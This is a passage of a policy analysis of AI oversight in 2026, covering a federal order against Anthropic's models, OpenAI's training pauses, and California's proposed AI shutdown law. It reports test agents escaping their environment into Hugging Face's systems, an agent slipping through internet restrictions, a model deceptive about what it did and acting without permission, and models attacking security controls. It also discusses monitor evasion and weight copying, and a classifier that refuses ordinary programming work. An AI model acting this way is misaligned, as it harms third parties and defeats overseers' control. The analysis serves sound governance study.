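| What triggers action? | Amazon's report of a bypass | How serious a bypass has to be |
| Who decides? | The Commerce Secretary, without formal review by other departments | What part the White House played |
| On what evidence? | Amazon's report and, according to Kessler, the government's own evaluation | What the evaluation found and who carried it out |
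| How fast? | At once, three days after release | When officials first contacted Anthropic about the bypass |
| With what reasons? | Two legal provisions, without supporting facts | Why the department restricted these models and not similar ones |
| With what review? | None before the order took effect, and no court ruling afterwards | Whether access to a hosted model is an export |
| How does it end? | When the department sends another letter | What Anthropic had to do to obtain one |

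By comparison, the DMV had given Cruise its version of the facts in the suspension order, and the Garante had published the conditions under which ChatGPT could return.

### What other developers could learn

In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised developers to consider whether they needed controls to establish their users' nationality. A company with such controls could keep serving Americans under a similar order, but it would have to collect more personal data. The controls would also make the next order easier to issue, because fewer American voters would lose access.

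The release of GPT-5.6 suggested another precaution, which is to start with a small group of government-approved customers. This favors large, well-known organisations over small companies like Legion.

Neither precaution establishes how strong a developer's safeguards must be. Reddie (2026) argued in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that no developer can make a model impossible to jailbreak, so a government that demands perfect safeguards would leave no useful frontier models on the market. A developer that does not know how much imperfection the government will tolerate has a reason to block anything doubtful, as Anthropic did with its new classifier. The model then refuses more of programmers' ordinary work.

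Mayer Brown suggested a public alternative. Once the government identifies the technical features that concern it, BIS could add models with those features to an existing temporary category of controlled items. Every developer would then face the same threshold and could check its own models against it.

Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a severity scale for jailbreaks. The draft scores each jailbreak by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it.

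The hard part will be combining the scores. On Anthropic's account, the Fable bypass would score low for added capability and for breadth. Because the technique was simple, it might score high on the other two criteria. Suppose the scores are 1, 1, 8 and 8 out of 10. The average of 4.5 suggests a moderately serious problem. But if a jailbreak that adds almost nothing to existing tools can never count as serious, the same bypass is trivial. Anthropic's proposal does not yet specify how to combine the scores, so a developer and an official could agree on all four and still disagree about whether to take the model offline.

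## OpenAI's training pauses of 2026

OpenAI stopped some of its work several times between July and September 2026, after agents it was testing broke into another company's systems and its next model, GPT-6 Astra, proved much better at hacking than its predecessor. No regulator had ordered it to stop training. OpenAI had a written safety framework throughout, but the framework clearly required only part of what the company did.

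### High and Critical capabilities

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the second version of a policy the company first published in December 2023. It covers AI systems' ability to help people make biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and speed up AI research. OpenAI wrote it to prevent severe harm, which the company defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

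Each capability has two thresholds. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing danger, and Critical if it could create a danger without precedent. For cyberattacks, the thresholds work like this:

| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI must do |
|---|---|---|
| High | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and use of important software flaws | Secure the model during development, and add safeguards against misuse before release and against the model's own misbehavior before large-scale internal use |
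| Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal | Apply safeguards during development, even if it plans no release, and halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard |

The duty to halt is a rule, but it is weaker than it sounds because OpenAI can end the halt by specifying what adequate safeguards would be. A separate provision requires the safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development. OpenAI itself applies this standard when deciding whether to continue.

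Company leaders make the decisions in stages. If a model reaches a preset score on automated tests, it may have crossed a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, reviews the results and either decides whether the model has crossed the threshold or asks for deeper tests. The group weighs all the evidence, so a high score alone does not determine its decision. It then recommends safeguards, which OpenAI's top management can approve or reject. A committee of the board oversees these decisions.

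OpenAI may also change its requirements if a rival develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause when OpenAI introduced it. Safeguards can be stronger than a careless rival's and still be weak, so the protection depends mainly on OpenAI's judgment about overall risk. The company did not invoke the clause when it announced its pauses in August 2026.

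### From the July breach to the August restart

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then examined each workload before letting it resume.

Astra had no part in the breach, but its own test results soon caused alarm. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical. It paused internal Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security controls, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access. OpenAI had reached its conclusion only the night before publication, and it paused the work before making a formal finding.

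The framework requires additional safeguards for models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical, but it does not specify how likely that has to be. Anthropic had been in a similar position with Claude Opus 4, but had already written into its policy what to do when it could not rule out a dangerous capability.

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error from rewards. OpenAI described the pause in the past tense, so rivals and regulators may have learned of it only after it ended.

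OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while staff ran smaller training runs and tests to check the safeguards and gather evidence that the models were aligned, meaning that they behaved as intended and accepted human oversight. The company restarted the large run on 28 August, ten days after announcing the hold.

OpenAI disclosed the restart on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026), which also designated Astra as the company's first Critical model. Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI concluded in the same post that its safeguards were good enough for release, but it limited the model's most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers.

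Part of the evidence came from tests in which people or programs tried to get forbidden hacking help. Astra refused 91.5% of these requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Other safeguards, including classifiers and account monitoring, should lower that figure. Even after a large improvement in refusals, someone still has to judge whether all the safeguards together are sufficient.

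OpenAI also tested whether the models would attack surrounding security systems instead of solving a difficult assigned task. Sol tried in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. Astra's result is encouraging, but the company designed the test after the Hugging Face breach, and a model that passes it could still cause a different kind of accident.

In 2025 OpenAI expected, but did not promise, to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On 18 August it still described the update as future work, and it appears to have designated Astra Critical two weeks later without publishing the update. The August and September posts described many of Astra's safeguards, but outsiders had no published Critical standard for checking the company's claim that those safeguards were sufficient.

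### The 30-minute procedure

The August announcement also set a precise rule for stopping individual runs. Automated monitors look for signs of unauthorized access, data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards. If they detect a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. Those teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

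This puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants the run to continue. An agent would still have time to do damage, because OpenAI aims to issue the alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting the activity. The agent could keep working for about an hour before anyone has to stop it.

The procedure will probably stop many harmless runs. Suppose one run in 1,000 contains a real violation, and the monitors flag 95% of those and 1% of the others. Among 100,000 runs, they would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 999, so about 91% of alerts would be false. Staff could clear some of these alerts within half an hour and would have to pause the runs that triggered the rest. Pausing one run for a few hours does little harm compared with a serious breach, so a strict rule is easier to accept here than for all of a company's training. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing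 needed to run the models it watches.

### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September another agent got through a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. The company responded by pausing training of its most capable models. AP reported that OpenAI would resume only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place.

Days later, OpenAI shelved the planned release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. The model also went ahead with tasks without permission and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. The September pause did not affect GPT-6.1, according to the newspaper's report, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. OpenAI hoped to train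 later models from the same base.

OpenAI appears not to have announced whether the September pause has ended. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, OpenAI said it was slowing development and release and now trained frontier models without live internet access. An AI-assisted summary of a later company post, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), describes the pause as harming OpenAI's competitive position but gives no end date. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI has resumed training or, if it has, what made it confident enough to do so.

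The table compares each decision with the 2025 framework.

| Decision | Required, permitted or not covered? | Criteria for resuming or releasing |
|---|---|---|
| July: stop frontier models from running code or using internet tools in research clusters | Permitted. The framework requires a review if safeguards seem to be failing, but not a pause | None stated beforehand |
| 7 August: pause Astra work that does not meet stricter controls | Probably required, because Astra was at or near Critical | Meet the controls, which OpenAI described in general terms |
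| Two-week training pause, announced 18 August | Not covered. The framework has no rule for pausing training after an accident | None stated beforehand |
| Hold the largest run until 28 August | Probably required until safeguards were adequate, because the run was for future versions of Astra | Tested safeguards and more evidence of alignment, without a required score |
| 1 September: restrict Astra's hacking functions | Sufficient safeguards required, but not this particular restriction | No published test for wider access |
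| Late September: pause training of the most capable models | Permitted, and perhaps required if the models were Critical | Confidence in additional safeguards |
| Late September: shelve GPT-6.1 Astra | Permitted, and perhaps required if the model was Critical | None stated |

The entries marked "probably" and "perhaps" are uncertain because the framework's duties depend on forecasts and on whether safeguards are sufficient. The right-hand column is even weaker because OpenAI defined in some detail when a model becomes dangerous but never published a measurable condition for restarting a paused run. The Garante's conditions for ChatGPT's return were mostly easy to meet, but OpenAI and the public could see whether the company had met them.

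### Safety cases before training

OpenAI announced in August that it would revise the framework. It said it wanted a broader approach that would build on the framework and also cover training. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* put it more strongly, reporting that the company considered the original obsolete for models that can hack on their own.

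On 28 September, OpenAI proposed part of that approach in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, a developer should have to complete structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. The idea can also apply before deployment, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop.

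A safety case starts with a specific claim, divides it into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. For a training run, the main claim might be that the model will not damage anyone else's systems. The developer could support it with three smaller claims:

1. The model rarely tries to leave its test environment, as earlier tests show.
2. If it tries, the environment usually contains it, as simulated attacks show.
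3. If it gets out, monitors usually stop it before it does damage, as staged escapes show.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model tries to escape, a 5% chance that containment then fails, and a 10% chance that the monitors miss the escape. The chance of damage is 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.05%. But a model clever enough to escape may also be good at hiding. If the monitors miss 60% of escapes, the chance of damage rises to 0.3%, six times as high. The case therefore has to include evidence of how the safeguards perform together, as well as a good test result for each.

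*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the journalist 卜, describes how OpenAI wants people to challenge these arguments. Someone from another team looks for gaps, estimates the risk separately and writes a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. A research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. If a new problem, such as a security hole, later undermines the case, OpenAI should pause all the training that relied on that case. An unanswered priority alert also pauses the run automatically, whereas under the August procedure staff had to pause it themselves.

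These steps would make it clearer when a pause should end, because the team could resume once it had repaired the argument and the reviewers had accepted it. But OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration and was still working on a framework to codify the practices. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* noted that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of models inside or outside the company. All three reviewers are senior managers of the same company, so their vetoes would add less protection than three independent judgments. Mowshowitz welcomed the guidelines but also wanted vetoes for the board and technical staff.

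### Good judgment or temporary restraint

The pauses can be seen as evidence that good judgment works where rules do not yet cover a situation. OpenAI based its framework mainly on tests of what models can do and included no rule for pausing training after an accident. After the July breach, OpenAI could have done only what the text clearly required and kept training while it reviewed its safeguards. It stopped training instead, and later shelved a model over deception although the framework sets no numerical limit on it.

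The opposite interpretation is that this restraint lasts only as long as management wants it. OpenAI chose when to stop, what to stop and when it had done enough to continue. According to tbreak, Gina Neff, who directs a technology and democracy center at the University of Cambridge, called the August announcement "the case for safety by press release" and questioned whether voluntary safeguards work without government oversight.

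A pause is stronger evidence of a company's restraint when the company gives up more by pausing. OpenAI said meeting its new security requirements had involved great cost and delay, but it published no figures. When it shelved GPT-6.1, Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had the stronger top model, so the timing was commercially awkward for OpenAI. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the decision as part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. If so, OpenAI might have shelved GPT-6.1 without any special concern for public safety.

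The pressures on OpenAI could also change. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) listed competition, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Trump among the obstacles to a coordinated slowdown. OpenAI reduced one pressure by deciding not to go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work, but it can reverse that decision too. Its later proposal for shared safety thresholds rests partly on the argument that a developer that holds back alone may fall behind.

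David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned and argued that people should look beyond specific rules and laws to the culture of AI companies. Mowshowitz, who quotes him in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, added that determined people can game any reasonable set of rules. Their argument should concern supporters of both rules and discretion, because bad judgment makes discretion dangerous and can also defeat a written rule. By late November, employees at OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly questioning whether to train even more capable models before better safety methods existed, according to Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules*.

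The decisions between July and September are reasonable evidence that OpenAI's managers were willing to stop, but much weaker evidence about what the company will do next time. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI published a restart condition in advance and then kept to it while a rival moved ahead. Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause shows that OpenAI might not keep to a published condition, but outsiders would at least notice if it did not.

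### Who could have stopped the agents earlier

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that people control a system only if someone can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop the system in time, and has to answer for failing to do so. That person needs authority, information and independence. The paper proposes that every laboratory say publicly who can stop its work, and give a name, a date, a measurable number and an example of a stop it has used or tested.

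OpenAI does well on the last item because it has repeatedly stopped its own work. Its September guidelines also assign authority to specific positions, but Rosenbacke and colleagues want individuals named so that no one can shift the blame to a committee or job title.

Lack of information was the more serious problem before the breach. Engineers at OpenAI noticed some unauthorized traffic from agents in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. The people with authority to stop the agents could not use it properly because nobody had recognized the danger. The new monitoring should shorten such delays if the monitors recognize warning signs.

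Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that laboratories also publish how long each new model takes to build and how long an independent team needs to check it. Suppose a company starts a new generation every three months, but a full check takes four months and reviewers handle one generation at a time. After two years, the company will have started eight generations and the reviewers will have checked six. The company should state in advance which checks must be finished before the next major step. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that this does not eliminate discretion, because someone still has to define what counts as finished and verify it.

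Nobody outside OpenAI had the power to stop its training. Altman said in September that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. This would give the evaluators more information, but Rosenbacke and colleagues want a supervisor who can also halt a defined set of actions. The laboratory could not dismiss the supervisor, whose pay would come from a fund shared by several laboratories. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare the proposal to banking supervision, but point out that Switzerland's regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and never used the strongest one before the bank collapsed in 2023. An outside supervisor may therefore be as hesitant to use a veto as an inside one.

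The paper supports its proposals with fifty older mechanisms, from football referees to stock market halts, and finds that almost all began as one rule that one party adopted without waiting for others. This is a reason to think a laboratory can start alone. But the list gives little evidence of how often rules that start this way fail, and the paper acknowledges that governance theory does not prove its measures will work.

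### Lawsuits after the breach

Existing law gave outsiders only limited power over OpenAI's training decisions. In May 2026 the company published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it complies with California's law on frontier models and the EU's code of practice. Its procedures apply to released models, and to internal use in some cases where a model might get around oversight. OpenAI (2026) said that its separate Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included internal practices beyond what the law required. The company can therefore change some of its most important training rules without breaking a legal duty.

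In late September, Florida's attorney general asked a court for an emergency order to halt the development of ChatGPT until third parties had approved its safeguards. He argued that OpenAI had said it could not slow down unless the government forced it to. OpenAI replied that it was willing to work with states on industry-wide policies. Mowshowitz was unsure whether the case had merit, and some commentators doubted that it was compatible with the constitutional protection of free speech.

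In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI to hold it legally responsible for cyberattacks by its agents, as CalMatters reported. The lawsuit came in the same week as a proposal to let state officials shut down dangerous AI systems. No ruling in Bonta's case appears to be public.

A lawsuit over past attacks can affect how soon OpenAI pauses next time, though it does not decide when the company may resume training. Suppose a pause costs OpenAI 10 whether or not an attack was coming, and an attack that the pause would have prevented costs other people 990. If OpenAI counted all of that harm, it would pause once the probability of an attack was above 10/990, or about 1%. If it expects to pay only a tenth of the damage, pausing is in its own interest only above 10/99, or about 10%. If courts made it pay half, the threshold would fall to 10/495, or about 2%. Liability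 has this effect only if the payment grows with the harm, so a fine capped at $1 million, as under California's SB 53, would have little effect on the decision of a company as large as OpenAI.

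## Proposed laws for shutting down AI models in an emergency

While OpenAI's agents were attacking Hugging Face in July 2026, no California official had the authority to order them offline. In November, Governor Gavin Newsom's administration proposed a law that would let officials order a developer to shut down a dangerous model immediately. The developer could contest the order in court afterwards.

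### The bill Newsom vetoed and the law he signed

In 2024, Newsom had rejected a milder California bill, SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. It would have required developers of the largest models to have "the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" before they began training. The attorney general could have asked a court to enforce the bill, but no agency could have ordered a shutdown on its own. The duty would have covered only copies under the developer's control, because a developer cannot switch off a model that others have downloaded.

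Newsom called the bill "well-intentioned" but not the "best approach to protecting the public", according to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’*. In his veto message, he objected that the bill selected models by their cost and computing power, although a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous. This is the problem with proxies described in the introduction. It was a fair criticism of the bill's scope, but a weaker reason to reject the shutdown requirement, which would have been useful for the models the bill covered.

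After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for an alternative. Its leaders included Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who by November 2026 was Anthropic's chief global affairs officer and responded to the state's next report on the company's behalf. The group published its findings in June 2025. SB 53, which Newsom signed that autumn, drew on them.

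SB 53 relies on disclosure. Developers must explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, according to the California Legislature's digest of the law. An analysis for the California Assembly noted that the bill prescribed no particular standards for managing these risks. The bill also did not require developers to be able to shut down a model, according to an earlier Assembly analysis from July 2025.

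The law requires developers to report few incidents. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) noted that most reportable incidents must involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, so a developer in the same position could argue that it did not have to report the break-in.

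The table compares these two measures with the November 2026 proposal.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) | November 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers be able to shut down their models? | Yes | No | Yes, and they must prove it |
| Can state officials order a shutdown? | No, only a court | No | Yes, in an emergency |
| How soon must developers report serious incidents? | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 48 hours, or 24 hours for an imminent catastrophe |
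| Who checks developers' safety work? | Outside auditors | Nobody outside the company has to | Evaluators licensed by the state |

### What the November report proposes

By September 2026, Newsom had changed his mind about the shutdown requirement. On 18 September he ordered two state agencies to recommend new safety laws within two months. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cited attempts to create biological weapons with AI and agents that had defeated their developers' security. The order only asked experts to consider a shutdown requirement, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. Newsom had already signed two laws that month, one to certify independent evaluators and one to register and regulate AI auditors.

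The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated 16 November, and Newsom released it two days later. The state's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), named four outside advisers: Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson, Rob Reich and Jason Goldman. Three of them had worked for the federal government on technology policy or AI safety.

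The shutdown power would work in stages.

1. **Preparation.** Each large developer writes a shutdown plan, and an independent evaluator checks it. Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, adds that developers would have to look for ways a shutdown could fail, such as a model copying its weights elsewhere or an outsider gaining access to the controls.
2. **The developer's response.** If something goes wrong, the developer has the first duty to contain it. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* lists the measures it should have ready with its cloud providers: stopping training, disabling agents and restricting access.
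3. **The state's order.** If the danger is imminent and the developer cannot or will not contain it, the state can order a shutdown, which takes effect immediately.
4. **Limits on the order.** Officials must choose the least restrictive measure that would remove the threat. A complete shutdown is a last resort.
5. **Court review.** The developer can challenge the order and ask a judge to suspend it, but must obey in the meantime.
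6. **Withdrawal and inquiry.** Officials must withdraw the order once the imminent danger has passed. The Office of Emergency Services then investigates and updates its safety guidance.

UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by the Turkish news agency Anadolu, describes the last three stages most fully.

Unlike an emergency under Ackerman's scheme, which would lapse by itself, the order would last until officials decide that the danger has passed or a court intervenes.

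It is also unclear who in the state government would sign the order. If the Office of Emergency Services signed it, the office would later investigate its own decision. A law could avoid this by assigning the investigation to another body.

The report also proposes a slower measure, a cap on the share of a developer's computing power that may go to having AI systems do AI research. Developers would disclose this share every quarter, and the state could impose the cap if it judged the risk unacceptable. The cap's effect would depend heavily on how AI research is defined. A company that used 30% of its computing power for automated research could comply on paper with a 20% cap by renaming a third of that work "product testing".

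### How much proof an order would need

Accounts differ on what would trigger a shutdown. UA.News says it would require "compelling evidence" of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. Saxena, in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*, mentions an imminent danger that the developer "cannot or will not contain". CalMatters mentions only companies that refuse to act. Under Saxena's version, the state could stop a developer that is trying hard to contain the danger but failing, which it perhaps could not do under CalMatters' version.

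"Compelling evidence" is also ambiguous. An official might need convincing proof that a catastrophe is about to happen, or only that there is a serious risk of one. Suppose she needs to be 75% sure of a catastrophe. By the formula in the introduction, that threshold implies that a miss is only a third as bad as a false alarm, which makes no sense if a miss could lead to more than 50 deaths.

On the other reading, the evidence has to be strong but the probability of harm can be low. For example, an official might know from logs that an agent has entered a power company's control network, but think there is only a 5% chance that it will cause a deadly blackout. A 5% threshold implies that a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, which is a much more plausible ratio for a catastrophe. The law should therefore specify separately how strong the evidence must be and how likely the harm must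 be.

For routine compliance, Wiblin explains, the report would require developers to prove that they meet the state's standards, and a court could prohibit further development until they did. So if officials suspected a danger but could not prove it, they might do better to ask a court to stop the developer for failing to demonstrate compliance. That would protect the public only if the court acted before the danger became an emergency.

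### An incident hour by hour

An invented example shows how quickly the procedure could work. A San Francisco developer sells AI agents that maintain customers' computer networks. On a Monday morning, its engineers discover that some of the agents have entered the control systems of three water utilities, where they could change the amount of chlorine in the water.

| Time | Event | Part of the procedure |
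|---|---|---|
| Monday, 9:00 a.m. | Engineers discover the intrusion | The developer must start to contain it |
| 10:00 a.m. | The developer closes the accounts involved, but other agents continue through stolen accounts | The first measure fails |
| 11:00 a.m. | The developer reports the incident to the state | The deadline is 9:00 a.m. on Tuesday, because a catastrophe may be imminent |
| 1:00 p.m. | Officials ask the developer to disable all its agents. It refuses, because hospitals use them and it expects to find the stolen accounts by evening | The developer "will not" contain the danger, at least not at once |
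| 2:30 p.m. | The state orders the developer to disable the agents, except in hospital accounts that staff have checked by hand. Its chatbot stays online | The order takes effect immediately and uses the least restrictive measure |
| Tuesday, 10:00 a.m. | A judge refuses to suspend the order because the utilities are not yet secure | Court review |
| Thursday, noon | The utilities have replaced their passwords, and an evaluator confirms that the intrusion has ended. The state withdraws the order | Withdrawal |
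| The following weeks | The Office of Emergency Services investigates | Inquiry |

The order comes five and a half hours after the discovery, mainly because the developer reports the incident long before it has to. The developer could have waited until Tuesday morning, or until Wednesday morning if it had decided that no catastrophe was imminent, and the state could not have acted on the report before receiving it. Such delays are dangerous when agents copy themselves. If their number doubled every six hours, one agent would become 16 in 24 hours and 256 in 48.

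SB 53 already requires a report within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, so the proposal would change little for the clearest emergencies. It would help more by covering losses of control that have not hurt anyone. Officials could then learn from smaller incidents and recognise a dangerous one sooner.

The refusal at 1:00 p.m. would be the hardest step to judge because the developer is working on the problem but disagrees with the state about how fast it has to succeed. A law could avoid this argument by giving the developer a fixed time, perhaps two hours from the state's request, to show that it has contained the danger. OpenAI adopted a similar rule that gave its own staff 30 minutes to show that an alert was false.

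Officials can spare the hospitals only if the developer has already built a way to disable some accounts and leave others running, so a shutdown test should include partial measures as well as a complete stop. If the agents had copied the model's weights to a server abroad, no order to the developer could have stopped those copies. Al Bayan reports that the state acknowledges this limit in its proposal for models already running on independent servers.

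### Would California's test have allowed the June order?

California's proposal can be used to judge the public evidence behind the order that took Claude Fable 5 offline in June, although the proposal would not bind a federal department.

The evidence of an imminent catastrophe was weak, because the government published nothing to counter Anthropic's claim that other public models could find the same minor software flaws. Even if Fable had been better at finding such flaws, officials would have needed to explain how that advantage could soon lead to many deaths or enormous damage.

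Anthropic's later repair suggests it was able to contain the danger. It is less clear whether the company was willing to, because it has neither confirmed nor denied David Sacks's claim that it refused to act. If officials never asked for a repair, this condition was not met.

The order would probably also have failed the requirement to choose the least restrictive measure. Everyone lost access to both models, when the department could have asked Anthropic to block the relevant programming requests or limit them to known customers while the company worked on a fix.

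Based on the public evidence, the June order would not have met California's test. The department may have had classified evidence that would change this conclusion. A California court could examine such evidence in private before deciding whether to suspend an order.

The government may also have been right to act, and California's test may be too strict. An official with a credible but incomplete report of a dangerous bypass may have little time to gather evidence. For such cases, a law could require less proof for a 48-hour restriction on one function of a model, and keep the strict test for complete or longer shutdowns.

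### The lessons of COVID-19

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has called for AI emergency powers to have objective triggers and limited scope and duration. American states' experience during the COVID-19 pandemic supports the limit on duration in particular.

California's pandemic emergency lasted almost three years, from 4 March 2020 to 28 February 2023. The California Emergency Services Act requires the governor to end a state of emergency "at the earliest possible date that conditions warrant", and the legislature can also end one. But the act sets no expiry date, so an emergency continues until one of them ends it. The AI proposal includes a similar duty to withdraw an order once the danger has passed, which may be just as weak in practice.

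Other states introduced firmer limits. Kentucky's legislature limited many of the governor's emergency orders to 30 days unless lawmakers extended them. In May 2021, Pennsylvania's voters amended the state constitution so that a disaster declaration expires after 21 days unless the legislature extends it. In Michigan, the Supreme Court ruled in October 2020 that a 1945 emergency law gave the governor too much legislative power.

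Officials can renew a shutdown order when it expires after 21 days, so the fixed limit does not force them to ignore a model that is still dangerous on day 22. They have to present their evidence again, but that is a small burden compared with the harm from either a needless shutdown or a catastrophe.

Shutdown orders also differ from pandemic rules in ways that strengthen the case for giving the state this power. A pandemic order can close thousands of small businesses that cannot afford a lawsuit. A shutdown order would usually affect one wealthy developer, whose lawyers could challenge it in court the next day. An unjustified order is therefore less likely to last, but it could if the developer chose not to sue. Anthropic negotiated with the Commerce Department in June rather than suing it, and a developer that depends on its regulator's goodwill may do the same in California.

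### Precise triggers and unforeseen dangers

Cato's demand for objective triggers is harder to meet than its demand for time limits. If lawmakers list the events that justify a shutdown, they will leave out dangers that nobody has imagined. They may also choose the wrong measurements, as Newsom thought the legislature had done in SB 1047. Stock exchanges had to replace their numerical triggers after share prices rose, and the abilities of AI models change much faster than share prices do.

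General wording such as "imminent catastrophic threat" covers new dangers, but it also lets officials act for bad reasons. The dispute between Anthropic and the Trump administration shows that this is a practical concern. A governor could be tempted to treat a politically hostile company's model as an emergency while ignoring a similar model from a friendly company.

A law could combine predictable rules with emergency discretion by allowing longer shutdowns for emergencies it lists in advance. For instance, the list could include a model copying its weights outside the developer's control, and officials could then order a shutdown for 14 days. For an emergency not on the list, they could use a general clause to order a shutdown for 72 hours, which only a judge could extend. A mistaken or dishonest use of the general clause would then do three days of harm instead of two weeks. Lawmakers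 could add events to the list as they learned from incidents.

Clear criteria would also help defend the law in court. Wiblin, who supports the proposal, expects developers to claim that a shutdown order violates free speech, that California is regulating activity outside its borders, or that developers are entitled to a hearing before the state acts. The Supreme Court considered a similar claim about hearings in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981). It upheld a law that let federal officials stop a mine immediately if it endangered the public. The law defined the danger in some detail and gave mine owners a quick way to request relief. A court could treat an AI model differently from a mine, particularly on free speech, but the ruling suggests that a shutdown before a hearing can be constitutional if the danger is urgent and review follows promptly.

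### Building the capacity to respond

Supporters of "radical optionality" want governments to invest heavily in information, expertise and legal authority now, so that they can choose a forceful response later without committing to one today. Schuett and colleagues made a related argument for using broad principles until regulators knew enough to write detailed rules.

Expert evaluators could help the two officials from the introduction agree on whether to shut down a model. Both officials put the probability of danger at 3%, but one would act at 1% and the other at 10%. Suppose the state's evaluators have a test that detects 90% of real dangers and gives a false alarm in 10% of harmless cases. After a positive result, the probability of danger rises to 0.027/(0.027 + 0.097), or about 22%, so both officials order a shutdown. After a negative result, it falls to 0.003/(0.003 + 0.873), or about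 0.3%, so both wait. They reach the same decision in either case, without changing their views of how bad a catastrophe would be.

Wiblin warns that there are too few qualified evaluators to examine every developer in depth, and that California will need time and money to hire its own specialists. The evaluators' independence is also a problem. CalMatters reported that Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors were "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies. The November report suggests that the state consider assigning evaluators to developers, which would make it less risky for evaluators to report bad news.

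The federal government may be losing expertise when it needs more. Federal News Network's *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) argued in October that any collective effort on AI had to include rebuilding the government's knowledge. The June order supports this argument, because it never became clear who in the Commerce Department had analysed Fable.

Expertise cannot replace legal authority, though. A state with excellent evaluators but no shutdown law could do little more during a dangerous incident than ask the developer to stop. The California DMV could suspend Cruise because it had both the video and regulations that let it act immediately. Waiting until the experts are ready would also leave a state without shutdown power if the first emergency came sooner. A short-lived power with a high threshold for use limits the damage that inexperienced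 officials can do in the meantime.

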